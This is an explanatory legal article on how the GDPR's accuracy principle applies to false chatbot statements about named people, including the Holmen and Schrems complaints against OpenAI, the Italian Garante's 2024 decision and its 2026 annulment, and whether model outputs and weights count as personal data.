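# The GDPR accuracy principle and false statements by language models about named people

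## The accuracy rule and the complaints about ChatGPT

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of information about individuals. Its accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires that personal data be accurate and that whoever is in charge of the data take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. EU law has had a rule like this since 1995, when the obvious case was a wrong entry in a file. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have added a different case, because they answer questions about real, named people and some of the answers are hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Lawyers disagree about whether such an answer is personal data, whether the accuracy principle covers opinions and inferences or only facts, and what a company must do if it cannot simply edit the false statement out of its model.

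The complaint that has drawn most attention to these questions concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, who asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" noyb, a data protection campaign group based in Vienna, filed the complaint on his behalf on 20 March 2025. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), the reply described a man known for a family tragedy. It stated that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their Trondheim home in December 2020, and that he had been convicted of murdering both and attempting to murder a third, and sentenced to 21 years in prison. It added that the case had shocked the country and received wide media coverage.

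None of this had happened. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, and he has never held public office or attracted public attention. But the reply was right that he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb adds that the age gap in the story was close to the real gap between his children. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Meyerdierks and Jansen, 2026) points out that the true details matter because, together with his full name, they tie the story to one man.

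noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune its model (that is, to train it further on selected examples) so that it would produce accurate results about Holmen. The group also asked for a temporary restriction on OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and it suggested a fine. The only breach it alleged was of Article 5(1)(d). Its argument on that point takes a few lines: the output was false, OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to ensure accuracy, and so OpenAI broke the rule. noyb did not name a particular step that OpenAI could have taken before the answer appeared and had failed to take, which leaves a good deal for the regulator to work out.

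Holmen had first complained to OpenAI directly and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". Once the complaint was public, an OpenAI spokesperson told Davies (*OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*, 2025) that the company was still reviewing it and that it related to a version of ChatGPT since enhanced with online search to improve accuracy. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepted that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer after that change, but objected that the false information might still be in the system and that Holmen had no way to check. The strength of this objection depends on where the story came from. Meyerdierks and Jansen stress that a hallucination is newly generated content and does not reproduce an error in the training data. If they are right, there may never have been a false record about Holmen to delete, apart from the saved conversation itself. noyb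 also worries that ChatGPT by default feeds such conversations back into training.

As far as anyone knows, only Holmen read the answer before he made it public. In *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, Smith (2025) reports a Californian lawyer's view that this would be an obstacle to a defamation claim in the United States, because nobody had communicated the falsehood to a third party. The accuracy principle does not require communication to a third party.

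### What the GDPR requires

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It also requires the person or organisation in charge to take "every reasonable step" to ensure that inaccurate data are erased or corrected without delay. For this second duty, whether data are inaccurate depends on the purpose they are used for. A ten-year-old address is accurate in a record of where somebody used to live but inaccurate on a delivery list. The GDPR does not define "accurate", and much of the disagreement about opinions and inferences comes from the lack of a definition.

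Article 5(2) makes the controller accountable: it must comply with the principles in Article 5(1), including accuracy, and be able to demonstrate that it does. A company that faces an accuracy complaint therefore has to show what it did to comply, rather than just wait for the regulator to prove the case.

These duties apply whether or not anyone complains. Articles 16 and 17 also give individuals rights they can invoke themselves. Article 16, the right to rectification, entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected "without undue delay". Taking into account the purposes of the processing, they can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own. Article 17 gives a right to erasure on a closed list of grounds, subject to exceptions that include freedom of expression. The list includes unlawful processing but not inaccuracy, so a person who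 wants a false statement erased under Article 17 will usually have to argue that the breach of the accuracy principle made the processing unlawful.

Under the GDPR, Holmen is the data subject, the identifiable living person whom the data are about. The controller decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for compliance. noyb named OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the group's American operating company, as the controller. Each country has a supervisory authority, an independent regulator that handles complaints. It can order a controller to comply, restrict its processing, and impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, so its authority, Datatilsynet, could receive Holmen's complaint. The national authorities agree on common guidance through the European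 Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes the final decision on what the GDPR means, and its interpretation binds national courts.

### Two meanings of "inference"

The word "inference" has different meanings in data protection law and computer science. In data protection law, an inference is a conclusion about a person that someone or some system draws from other information. For example, a lender may conclude from a customer's payment history that she will probably default. That conclusion is inferred data because the customer did not supply it and nobody observed it. In computer science, inference means running a trained model. Training sets the model's internal numbers, and during inference the model uses them to compute an output from an input. ChatGPT produces all its text, including recipes and sonnets, by inference in this second sense.

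Sometimes a system both runs a model and draws a conclusion about a person, as when the lender runs a trained model on the customer's records and gets a prediction about her. OpenAI's system certainly ran a model, but it is much less clear that it drew a conclusion about Holmen from information about him, since nothing in his life pointed towards a murder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) keeps the two ideas separate. It lists "inferred" and "generated" information as different states and uses "model and inference" as the name of a technical layer, though it describes this vocabulary as its own and not an established taxonomy.

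ChatGPT produces its output by inference in the engineer's sense, which means running the model. That alone doesn't make the output inferred data in the lawyer's sense, so it doesn't justify giving the output whatever treatment the law gives to opinions. When lawyers argue about whether the accuracy principle covers inferences, they mean conclusions about people. Whether a hallucinated biography contains any such conclusion is a separate question.

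### The wrong date of birth

noyb had filed an earlier complaint on 29 April 2024, with the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB). The facts were far less dramatic. ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure when it could have replied that it did not have the information. The complaint left the person unnamed, but Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer and activist who founded noyb, confirmed to Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's 'hallucinations'*, that it was him.

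Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the wrong birth date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused, saying that correction was not possible. It could filter or block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. That is a poor option for a public figure, who may want ChatGPT to provide other information about him. noyb also says that OpenAI did not properly tell him what data it held on him and where they came from. noyb asked the DSB to investigate what OpenAI does to ensure accuracy, to order it to answer the request for access and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and to impose a fine.

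OpenAI's refusal is known mainly through noyb, and it is only partly consistent with what the company told the Italian regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, in the same period. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI said in November 2023 that it corrects inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and that where this is not enough it keeps the person's information out of the output altogether. It described the same two steps at a hearing on 11 April 2024, less than three weeks before noyb filed its complaint. Yet OpenAI offered Schrems only the second step, and nothing public explains why it could not correct something as simple as a date.

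Of the two noyb complaints, the one about a date of birth raises the accuracy question most simply. A date of birth is clearly a fact rather than an opinion, and it can be checked against a register. A wrong date also does little harm, so the complaint is a good test of whether the duty of accuracy depends on damage to reputation.

### How the complaints reached Ireland

Both cases have ended up with the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) through a mechanism known as the one-stop shop. When a company's processing affects people in several countries and its main or only EU establishment is in one of them, that country's authority leads and the others cooperate with it. A company with no EU establishment has to deal with each national authority separately. OpenAI was in that position until 15 February 2024, when the DPC formally recognised OpenAI Ireland Limited as OpenAI's EU establishment.

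In May 2024 the Austrian authority (DSB) attempted conciliation and announced that it would send the complaint to Ireland if the attempt failed. According to the procedural log on noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* page, OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request in June, but noyb considered the reply still incomplete. The log also shows that the DSB took the view in September that it did not have sole jurisdiction, and that the Irish DPC passed the file to one of its complaint-handling units in January 2025. In October 2026, about two and a half years after the filing, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the case as pending.

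In Holmen's case, noyb tried to prevent the same transfer. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real say over the language model. A LinkedIn search had found 22 employees there, mostly in sales and customer support, and as far as noyb could tell, the decisions about ChatGPT were made in San Francisco. Even if the Irish company shared in those decisions, noyb added, a complainant may choose which of several joint controllers to pursue, and Holmen had chosen the American one. The argument did not keep the case in Oslo. After two updates from Datatilsynet in spring 2025, noyb's log entry for 30 June lists the DPC as the lead authority. Meyerdierks and Jansen also reported in October 2026 that the DPC was handling the complaint, which noyb's log still listed as pending in late November.

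A third complaint, older than the other two, came from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik. In 2023 he complained to the Polish authority, UODO, about biographical details that ChatGPT had hallucinated about him. UODO opened an investigation, and authorities in Spain, France and several German states also investigated ChatGPT. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written just after the Italian fine was overturned in March 2026, reports that no authority other than Italy's had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. No outcome of Olejnik's complaint appears to have become public since. The EDPB had set up a ChatGPT task force in April 2023 to coordinate the national inquiries, but its May 2024 report offered only preliminary views.

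### The Italian case

Italy is the only country where a regulator took a ChatGPT case to a decision, and accuracy was among the regulator's concerns from the first week. On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The regulator, the Garante, opened an inquiry and found other problems, including that some of ChatGPT's statements about people were inaccurate. On 30 March it temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. The Garante agreed in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met a series of conditions.

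One of the nine conditions concerned false output. It required OpenAI to put a tool on its website through which people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, could have their personal data corrected if the system had processed it inaccurately in generating content. The Garante accepted that correction might be technically impossible, and in that case required OpenAI to erase the data. OpenAI replied at the end of April that it was still researching rectification and that people could meanwhile contact it by email or through an online form.

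In January 2024 the Garante formally charged OpenAI with, among other things, a breach of Article 5(1)(d). It reasoned that the "generation" of inaccurate or outdated personal data conflicts with the accuracy principle, and it gave little further argument. The quotation marks around "generation" are the Garante's own, and they are the only sign that it noticed anything unusual about applying the rule to newly written text. It assumed that the output was personal data and did not ask whether any of it might count as opinion.

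OpenAI did not contest those assumptions either, at least in the Garante's summary of its defence. The company pointed to its warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, its published evaluations, and studies in which its models hallucinated less than competitors' models. It described its procedure for correcting or blocking false statements. At the hearing it added that accuracy is a problem for generative AI systems in general. It also argued that any discussion of accuracy had belonged with the Irish authority since February 2024.

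The Garante adopted its decision, No. 755, on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The table lists the charges and their results.

| Subject of the charge | GDPR provision | Result in Decision 755 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No notice to the Garante of the March 2023 data leak | Article 33 | Breach |
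| No legal basis identified before processing began | Articles 5(2) and 6 | Breach |
| Inadequate information to users and non-users | Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Breach |
| No age checks | Articles 24 and 25(1) | Breach |
| Children's consent | Article 8 | Charge dropped |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign ordered in 2023 | Article 83(5)(e) | Breach |
| False statements about people | Article 5(1)(d) | No breach found, no fine |

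The accuracy charge in the last row most likely went to the DPC because it concerned a continuing breach, so the row does not record an acquittal. The Garante considered itself competent only for breaches that were over before OpenAI's Irish establishment took effect on 15 February 2024, and it held that continuing ones belonged to the DPC. A failure to notify a leak within 72 hours is over when the deadline passes, while a chatbot that goes on producing false statements about people is a natural example of a continuing breach. In its press release on the decision, *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024), the Garante announced that it had sent the file to the DPC to look into possible continuing infringements. Its treatment of Article 8 supports this reading, because there it considered the merits and explained why the charge failed.

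On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled Decision 755 in full. The judge, Damiana Colla, upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of challenge, which concerned competence, and did not rule on the other nine, which she treated as absorbed. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its only European establishment while a case against it is pending, the case passes to that country's authority, at any point before a final decision. OpenAI Ireland had that status from February 2024, and the Garante adopted Decision 755 more than eight months later.

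The Garante had replied that it kept jurisdiction over breaches that had already ended. The judge found no legal basis for treating those breaches differently. She also objected that a court would have to settle what kind of breach it was, which is part of the merits, before it could know which authority may decide. *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), an analysis on the European Law Blog, disputes the result. It argues that the DPC gets its competence from the Irish establishment and so can hardly punish conduct that ended before that establishment existed. If so, excluding the Garante leaves no authority responsible for the launch period. The gap is smaller for accuracy than for the other charges, because false statements that ChatGPT produced after February 2024 fall to the DPC on either view.

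The judgment does not address whether hallucinations breach Article 5(1)(d). None of OpenAI's ten grounds raised the issue, because the Garante had imposed no penalty for it. Neither the fine nor its annulment was therefore a ruling on whether OpenAI's outputs comply. The Garante has temporarily removed Decision 755 from its website because of the judgment. The annulment did not cover the April 2023 order, which required correction or, failing that, erasure. But that order was only a condition for lifting an interim measure, not a finding that OpenAI had broken the accuracy principle.

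That leaves the DPC to decide the two noyb complaints without a precedent from Italy. Unlike noyb and the Garante, it will also have to start by asking whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen regard that question as harder than whether Article 5(1)(d) was breached in Holmen's case.

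## Whether a generated statement about a person is personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". If a chatbot's answer falls outside this definition, the accuracy principle does not apply to it, even if it is false and harmful.

In *Russmedia Digital and Inform Media Press* (CJEU, 2025), the court repeated its settled view that "any information" potentially covers every kind of information, objective or subjective. This includes opinions, as the court had held in *Nowak* in 2017. The definition of personal data does not require that a human wrote the information or that it is held in a file.

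Information "relates to" a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, gives an example of each. A medical record relates to the patient by its content, because it describes her. The value of a house relates to the owner by its purpose when an official uses it to calculate his taxes. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes can relate to the drivers by its effect, since the firm could also use it to see who is taking a break. ChatGPT's statement that Holmen was a murderer attributes an action to him, so it relates to him by its content, and a regulator would not need to consider its purpose or effect.

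A person is "identified or identifiable" if somebody can distinguish them from others in a given context and so treat them differently. A name may be enough, or a combination of details that only one person has. In a hallucinated biography, the true details usually identify the person, and the false details are then information about that person.

### Why false information can qualify

A statement about a person can be personal data even if it is false, so ChatGPT's claim that Holmen committed murder is not excluded just because he murdered nobody. The Article 29 Working Party, the body of national regulators that preceded the EDPB, wrote in its Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data that information need not be true or proven to count. It pointed out that data protection law already allows for incorrect information by giving people the right to challenge it. If data stopped being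 personal when they were wrong, the right to rectification in Article 16 would have nothing to correct. It doesn't follow that every false sentence containing a name is personal data.

The CJEU has come closest to this question in *Russmedia*. In August 2018 an unknown person placed an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The CJEU treated it as settled that the advertisement contained personal data. It then held that information about a person's sex life remains sensitive data under Article 9 even if it is untrue and harmful. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, and Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, both take this to mean that false allegations get the same enhanced protection as true ones.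 Only personal data can be sensitive data under Article 9, so the false claim must have been personal data.

This is good but imperfect authority for Holmen. The court did not have to address an argument that false claims fall outside Article 4(1). The advertisement contained a real telephone number and real photographs, and its author meant readers to believe it. Alleged crimes also come under Article 10 rather than Article 9, although it is hard to see why falsity would matter under one and not the other.

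The CJEU also held that Russmedia was a controller of the woman's data, jointly with the anonymous advertiser, even though it had not written the advertisement. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms allowed it to copy, modify and pass on their content. It therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication, and refuse them unless the advertiser was the person concerned or could show that person's explicit consent or another exception. It could not avoid these duties by relying on EU law's immunity for hosting services. A company whose own model composes the text would find it even harder to deny that it influences the processing. But Korpisaari warns against reading a general duty to monitor into the judgment. Much of the court's concern was also about publication to the whole internet, whereas a chatbot normally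 gives its answer to one user.

### Factual or fictional appearance

Meyerdierks, a partner at the law firm GSK Stockmann, and Jansen, a director of AI and privacy strategy at Volkswagen, propose that a hallucination is personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. This test is compatible with Opinion 4/2007 and with *Russmedia* because it does not depend on whether the statement is true, so a false statement that appears factual is still personal data.

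Such a test probably fits best under the phrase "relating to" in Article 4(1). One could argue that a recognisable invention is about a character with a real person's name, and so does not relate to that person. The EDPB says the link to a person should be assessed in light of all the circumstances, which would include a user's request for fiction.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a comic short story in which her neighbour, whom she names, robs a bank. She knows the robbery never happened because she asked for the story. Under Meyerdierks and Jansen's test, the robbery is not personal data about the neighbour. If the story also gives his real street and job, those details are still personal data, so it makes more sense to apply the test to each statement than to the story as a whole.

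Now suppose she asks who the neighbour is, and the chatbot replies with a short biography saying he served four years for robbing a bank. The claim is just as false, but she asked for information and the answer looks like information. The answer is personal data under this test, and so is the one Holmen received.

The test is harder to apply when someone shares a text outside the conversation that produced it. If the user posts three sentences of the tractor story in a neighbourhood group and leaves out her request, some readers may take them for an accusation. Whether a text appears fictional depends on the reader and the context they have, so a regulator would have to decide whose reading counts. For the chatbot company's own processing, the obvious choice is the user who receives the reply. For the repost, it would be the members of the group, and the user would be responsible for the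 repost.

Article 85 of the GDPR also weighs against excluding fiction from the definition of personal data. It requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, expressly including literary expression. This suggests that a literary text about a real person can contain personal data, since otherwise there would be little to reconcile. The point is not conclusive, because memoirs and biographies are literary too. But a court could also protect the short story by accepting that it contains personal data and finding that it is not inaccurate for its purpose, since nobody uses the tractor story to find out whether the neighbour has robbed a bank. This looks like the safer route, because it keeps the rest of the GDPR in place. A woman whom a user names in a requested pornographic story could still invoke her other data protection rights, which she could not do if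 the story contained no personal data about her.

The choice between the two routes makes no difference to noyb's complaints. ChatGPT presented both Schrems's date of birth and Holmen's conviction as fact.

### Training data, weights and output

A language model's provider might hold personal data in three places. The training data are the texts the model learns from, including huge numbers of web pages that name people. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and the output is the text it generates for a user. Regulators broadly agree that training data and output can contain personal data, but they disagree about the weights.

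The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from one of Germany's regional authorities, argues that a language model stores no personal data. Its argument starts with how models process text. Software first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. In the paper's example, the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The model contains numbers for predicting the next token, not the sentence or the name. These numbers make "ller" likely after "Mü", and make "ogen" likely after "gel" in some contexts and "b" in others (*gelb* means yellow).

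The authority then compares the fragments "Mü" and "ller" with things the CJEU has accepted as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The fragments don't, and in the authority's view neither do the numbers that connect them. On that view, the weights don't relate to anyone, so it doesn't matter what means someone might have to identify a person from them.

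Researchers have made models reproduce passages of their training data, including information about people. The Hamburg DPA replies that this usually takes a deliberate attack, which may require disproportionate effort or break the law, and that telling a reproduced passage from an invented one requires the original training data. It also points out that a model can produce a correct detail by coincidence. The correct home town and number of sons in Holmen's case therefore do not prove that the model had stored anything about him.

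The paper gives an example close to the noyb complaints, in which someone types their own name into a company's chatbot and gets incorrect information back. They can ask the company for access, rectification and, if the conditions are met, erasure, at least for the input and output. They have no such rights regarding the model, and the authority adds in a footnote that the accuracy principle does not apply to the model either.

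Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that a model is itself personal data if people can extract personal data from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. In reply to the Hamburg authority, they say that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR. A JPEG file is also just numbers until software displays it as a face. They reject the Danish authority's comparison of a model with a statistical report, because nobody can query a report with a name and get back facts about that person. They also point out that data do not have to be fully accurate to be personal, so unreliable recall does not exempt a model.

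They also experimented on GPT-J 6B, a small open model, which completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They used an editing technique called MEMIT to change the weights so that the completion became "Macron". The answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower did not change, which suggests that the edit was fairly specific. But when they asked about the president in different words, the output was still "Trump".

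The experiment is decent evidence that weights can encode a fact about a named person and that someone can partly change that encoding. It is weaker evidence about private citizens. Nolte and colleagues chose a president to avoid exposing anyone less known, but they also report that models are more likely to memorise what appears often in the training data. Holmen's name presumably appears there very rarely, while a president's appears millions of times.

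The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish DPC had requested, adopted neither position in full. The EDPB held that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" and told national authorities to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that somebody directly extracts personal data about the people whose data was used in training and that a user obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. This case-by-case test is incompatible with Hamburg's general thesis that no model ever stores personal data. Nolte and colleagues read the Opinion as implying that most models are personal data, which goes further than its wording.

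A model can also generate a claim that was never in its training data, such as the false statement that Holmen had been convicted of murder. In the Hamburg data protection authority's view, such a claim exists only in the output and in the provider's records of the conversation. Holmen could have it corrected or erased there, but he could not demand a change to the model, even if the next user who types his name gets the same story.

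On Nolte and colleagues' view, if the model had memorised where Holmen lives, the weights would contain personal data about him, and his rights would extend to them. But the model cannot have memorised a murder that no training text mentioned, so this view is of limited help to him. The EDPB's two likelihoods do not settle the matter either, because both concern personal data that the developer used in training.

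Schrems could still argue that the weights contain the false claim in the sense that users can reliably get it out of the model. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time somebody asks, users can retrieve that answer as reliably as a memorised fact, and the format in which it is stored still doesn't matter. This argument would help Schrems if ChatGPT kept giving the same wrong date of birth. If it gave a different date each time, it would be better described as guessing, and there would be no particular false date in the weights to correct. noyb reports that ChatGPT repeatedly got the date wrong, which is consistent with both possibilities.

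Some false claims also have a partial basis in the training data. Magnussen and Böhme (2026) describe the case of Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot presented as a criminal. The crimes it attributed to him all came from cases he had reported on. The training texts probably connected his name with those crimes because he was the journalist, and the model wrongly made him the perpetrator. On Nolte and colleagues' view, one can reasonably argue that the weights hold personal data about Bernklau that contribute to the false statement. It is much harder to find comparable data for Holmen.

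### Who has to be able to identify the person

In September 2025 the CJEU ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on who must be able to identify someone for data to count as personal. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names, and had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them. *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) summarises the ruling as saying that such data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. Comments that the SRB could trace to the people who wrote them might be anonymous for Deloitte. The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people about recipients, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and could identify the commenters.

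A chatbot company might use this ruling to argue that a name in an output does not identify anyone to the company, which has never heard of the person and keeps no register to check. The argument is weak for a distinctive full name, because the EDPB counts a simple web search among the means of identification and warns against relying on a company's lack of motive to identify anyone.

The argument also fails because the chatbot's user may know who the person is. According to the EDPB, if a company is reasonably likely to pass information to somebody who may be able to identify the person, the information is personal data for that transfer, and indirectly for the company as well. A chatbot gives every answer to a user, and people who ask about a private citizen by name often know that citizen. The EDPB lists friends, colleagues and neighbours among those whose knowledge may matter.

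The draft guidelines also weaken Hamburg's point about illegal attacks on models. The EDPB accepts the CJEU's position that prohibited means normally do not count, but would count them where there is evidence of a concrete risk that somebody will use them anyway. The EDPB may still change the draft following the consultation, which ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

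The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change the definition of personal data in Article 4(1). Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, and would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The National Law Review reports that on 10 February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, broadly welcomed the package but expressed marked unease about this change. The EDPB still used the existing definition in its July guidelines, and there has been no report of the change becoming law.

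If it did, it would make little difference to someone with a rare name, because the chatbot company could identify them with a web search. It would matter more when only the user can tell who an answer is about, because the company could then argue that the answer was not personal data in its hands.

### Shared names

Many people share a name, so a name alone often does not identify one person. According to Opinion 4/2007, a very common surname does not single anyone out in a whole country but may well do so in a classroom. The EDPB gives a similar example of a street where several people are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs. If only one person is doing both, the combination identifies them.

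If a user asks "Who is John Smith?" and a chatbot replies that John Smith is a convicted fraudster, the reply probably relates to nobody in particular, because it could refer to any of tens of thousands of men and a reader can't tell which. If the reply adds that he is a dentist in a certain small town, and only one dentist there has that name, it relates to that dentist. It still relates to him if it gets his age wrong, as long as the other details identify him.

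The identifying details can also come from the user. If somebody asks about "John Smith, the dentist on Mill Street" and gets the answer "He was convicted of fraud in 2015", the answer is a statement about that dentist, even though it contains no name. A regulator therefore has to look at the prompt and the reply together, because the same reply could concern a different man in another conversation.

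Barczentewicz, in *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, uses the name John Smith to illustrate how a model can infer details from the prompt. Given only that name, a model may assume that the person is male, and given a job title, it may guess a birth year from how senior the job sounds. It would give these details for any John Smith. Barczentewicz contrasts them with details about people who appear so often in the training data that the model's weights represent them. A guessed birth year can still be personal data if the user has asked about an identifiable John Smith and the chatbot presents the guess as his.

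When a model mixes up two people, its answer may be information about both. Suppose a chatbot says that John Smith, a dentist, was convicted of fraud, when the person convicted was another man of the same name. The answer is false information about the dentist, who can ask for it to be corrected. It may also be true information about the convicted man, if it includes enough detail about his case for a reader to recognise him.

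## Whether the accuracy rule covers opinions and inferences

Suppose a credit agency scores a customer's risk of defaulting on a loan at 30%, and a bank refuses to lend to her because of that score. The score is personal data. The Article 29 Working Party gave "Titius is a reliable borrower" as an example of personal data in Opinion 4/2007. Lawyers disagree about whether such a score can be inaccurate under Article 5(1)(d), and about what would make it inaccurate.

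The agency might have recorded three missed payments that belong to another customer with the same name. It might have had the right payments but used a formula that marks down everyone who has recently moved house, although people who move repay as reliably as people who don't. Or it might have made no mistake, and the customer would have repaid the loan anyway, as most people with a 30% risk do. Almost everyone agrees that the agency must correct the missed payments, but people disagree about whether it must also correct the formula or the score.

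In this debate, "opinion" covers any conclusion about a person drawn by interpreting facts about them, including a diagnosis, a job appraisal or a computer's prediction. Many authors use "inference" as a synonym. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) distinguishes inferences by whether they can be verified. A company can check its estimate of a woman's income by asking her, but it can't check the label "high-risk borrower" that way because the label is subjective, and it can't yet check a prediction that she will apply for a mortgage within two years. An argument about accuracy that works for the income estimate may therefore fail for the label.

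### The case for limiting the rule to facts

The German legal commentator Tobias Herbst and others think opinions cannot be inaccurate. *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) summarises their reasoning before disputing it. The argument is that data are accurate if they match reality, but an opinion depends on the framework used to interpret the facts, so it has no objective reality to match and is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Two lenders with different formulas can give the same customer different scores, and on this view there is no true score to compare them with.

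Regulators have sometimes used similar language. In its 2014 guidelines on search engines, the Working Party wrote that "accurate" in general means "accurate as to a matter of fact". The words "in general" leave room for exceptions. Four years later, the Working Party took a wider view of accuracy in its guidelines on profiling.

According to Dimitrova's *The rise of the personal data quality principle* (2021), lawyers generally accept that the accuracy principle legally applies to inferences, because inferences are personal data. They disagree about whether it can have any practical effect there. Some say it cannot, because nobody can establish whether an inference is accurate. Dimitrova complains that neither they nor most of their opponents support their positions with arguments.

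Herbst's argument is persuasive for pure evaluations, but it goes too far if it covers every inference. Suppose the agency infers from the customer's postcode that she earns 20,000 euros a year, when she actually earns 60,000. The agency used an interpretative framework to reach its figure, but the figure is still wrong in the ordinary sense and can be disproved with her payslip.

Another argument for the facts-only position comes from Eleanor Sharpston, who as an Advocate General gave the CJEU non-binding advice on how to decide cases. In *YS and M and S*, a Dutch immigration case, she wrote in December 2013 that "only information relating to facts about an individual can be personal data". Panopticon's *Legal analysis of individual’s situation is not their personal data* quotes her explanation that the definition should not cover everything in which facts about a person are embedded. In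 her view, a person's address is personal data, but an analysis of where that person is legally domiciled is not.

Sharpston accepted that a fact about somebody's weight could be expressed in kilos or with a word such as "underweight" or "obese". She excluded the reasoning that leads to the description, though she said that assessments and opinions might sometimes count as personal data. Her position is therefore more compatible with a right to correct a credit score than the quotation suggests, since the score looks more like the word "obese" than the reasoning behind it.

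Sharpston's argument also concerns a different provision, the definition of personal data. If she was right that only facts qualify, opinions fall outside data protection law altogether. The CJEU has since held that opinions can be personal data, so any argument for exempting them from the accuracy principle has to rest on the meaning of "accurate".

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs personal data that police and prosecutors use, contains something like that exemption. Dimitrova points to a passage in its preamble about the statements of witnesses, victims and suspects. Because these statements rest on personal perception and cannot always be verified, the accuracy requirement concerns only whether the person made the statement. A police file that correctly records what a witness said is accurate even if the witness was mistaken, though Dimitrova adds that the police can still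 verify the facts in the statement. The GDPR has no equivalent passage, and a rule designed to preserve testimony is a weak reason to exempt a lender's formula.

### The UK definition

UK law is closer to a facts-only rule than the GDPR is. Section 205 of the Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate personal data as data that are "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". The version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU does not define accuracy, and neither does the original. The section 205 definition formally applies to the Act, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also uses it to explain the accuracy principle in its guidance.

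According to the ICO's guidance, a recorded opinion is not necessarily inaccurate just because the person it is about disagrees with it or it later proves wrong. But the record must make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose opinion it is. If an organisation learns that an opinion rested on inaccurate data, it should record that too, so that the file does not mislead. The ICO's guidance on artificial intelligence treats predictions the same way. It describes many AI outputs as statistically informed guesses and tells organisations to label them as guesses in their records.

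Under this guidance, the credit agency would have to correct the missed payments, and it should not keep the old score on file without accounting for the correction. It could keep a score that the customer thinks is unfair, as long as it presents the score as an estimate. If the bank then records the estimate as "customer cannot repay loans", the bank's record is misleading about a matter of fact, although the agency's may not be.

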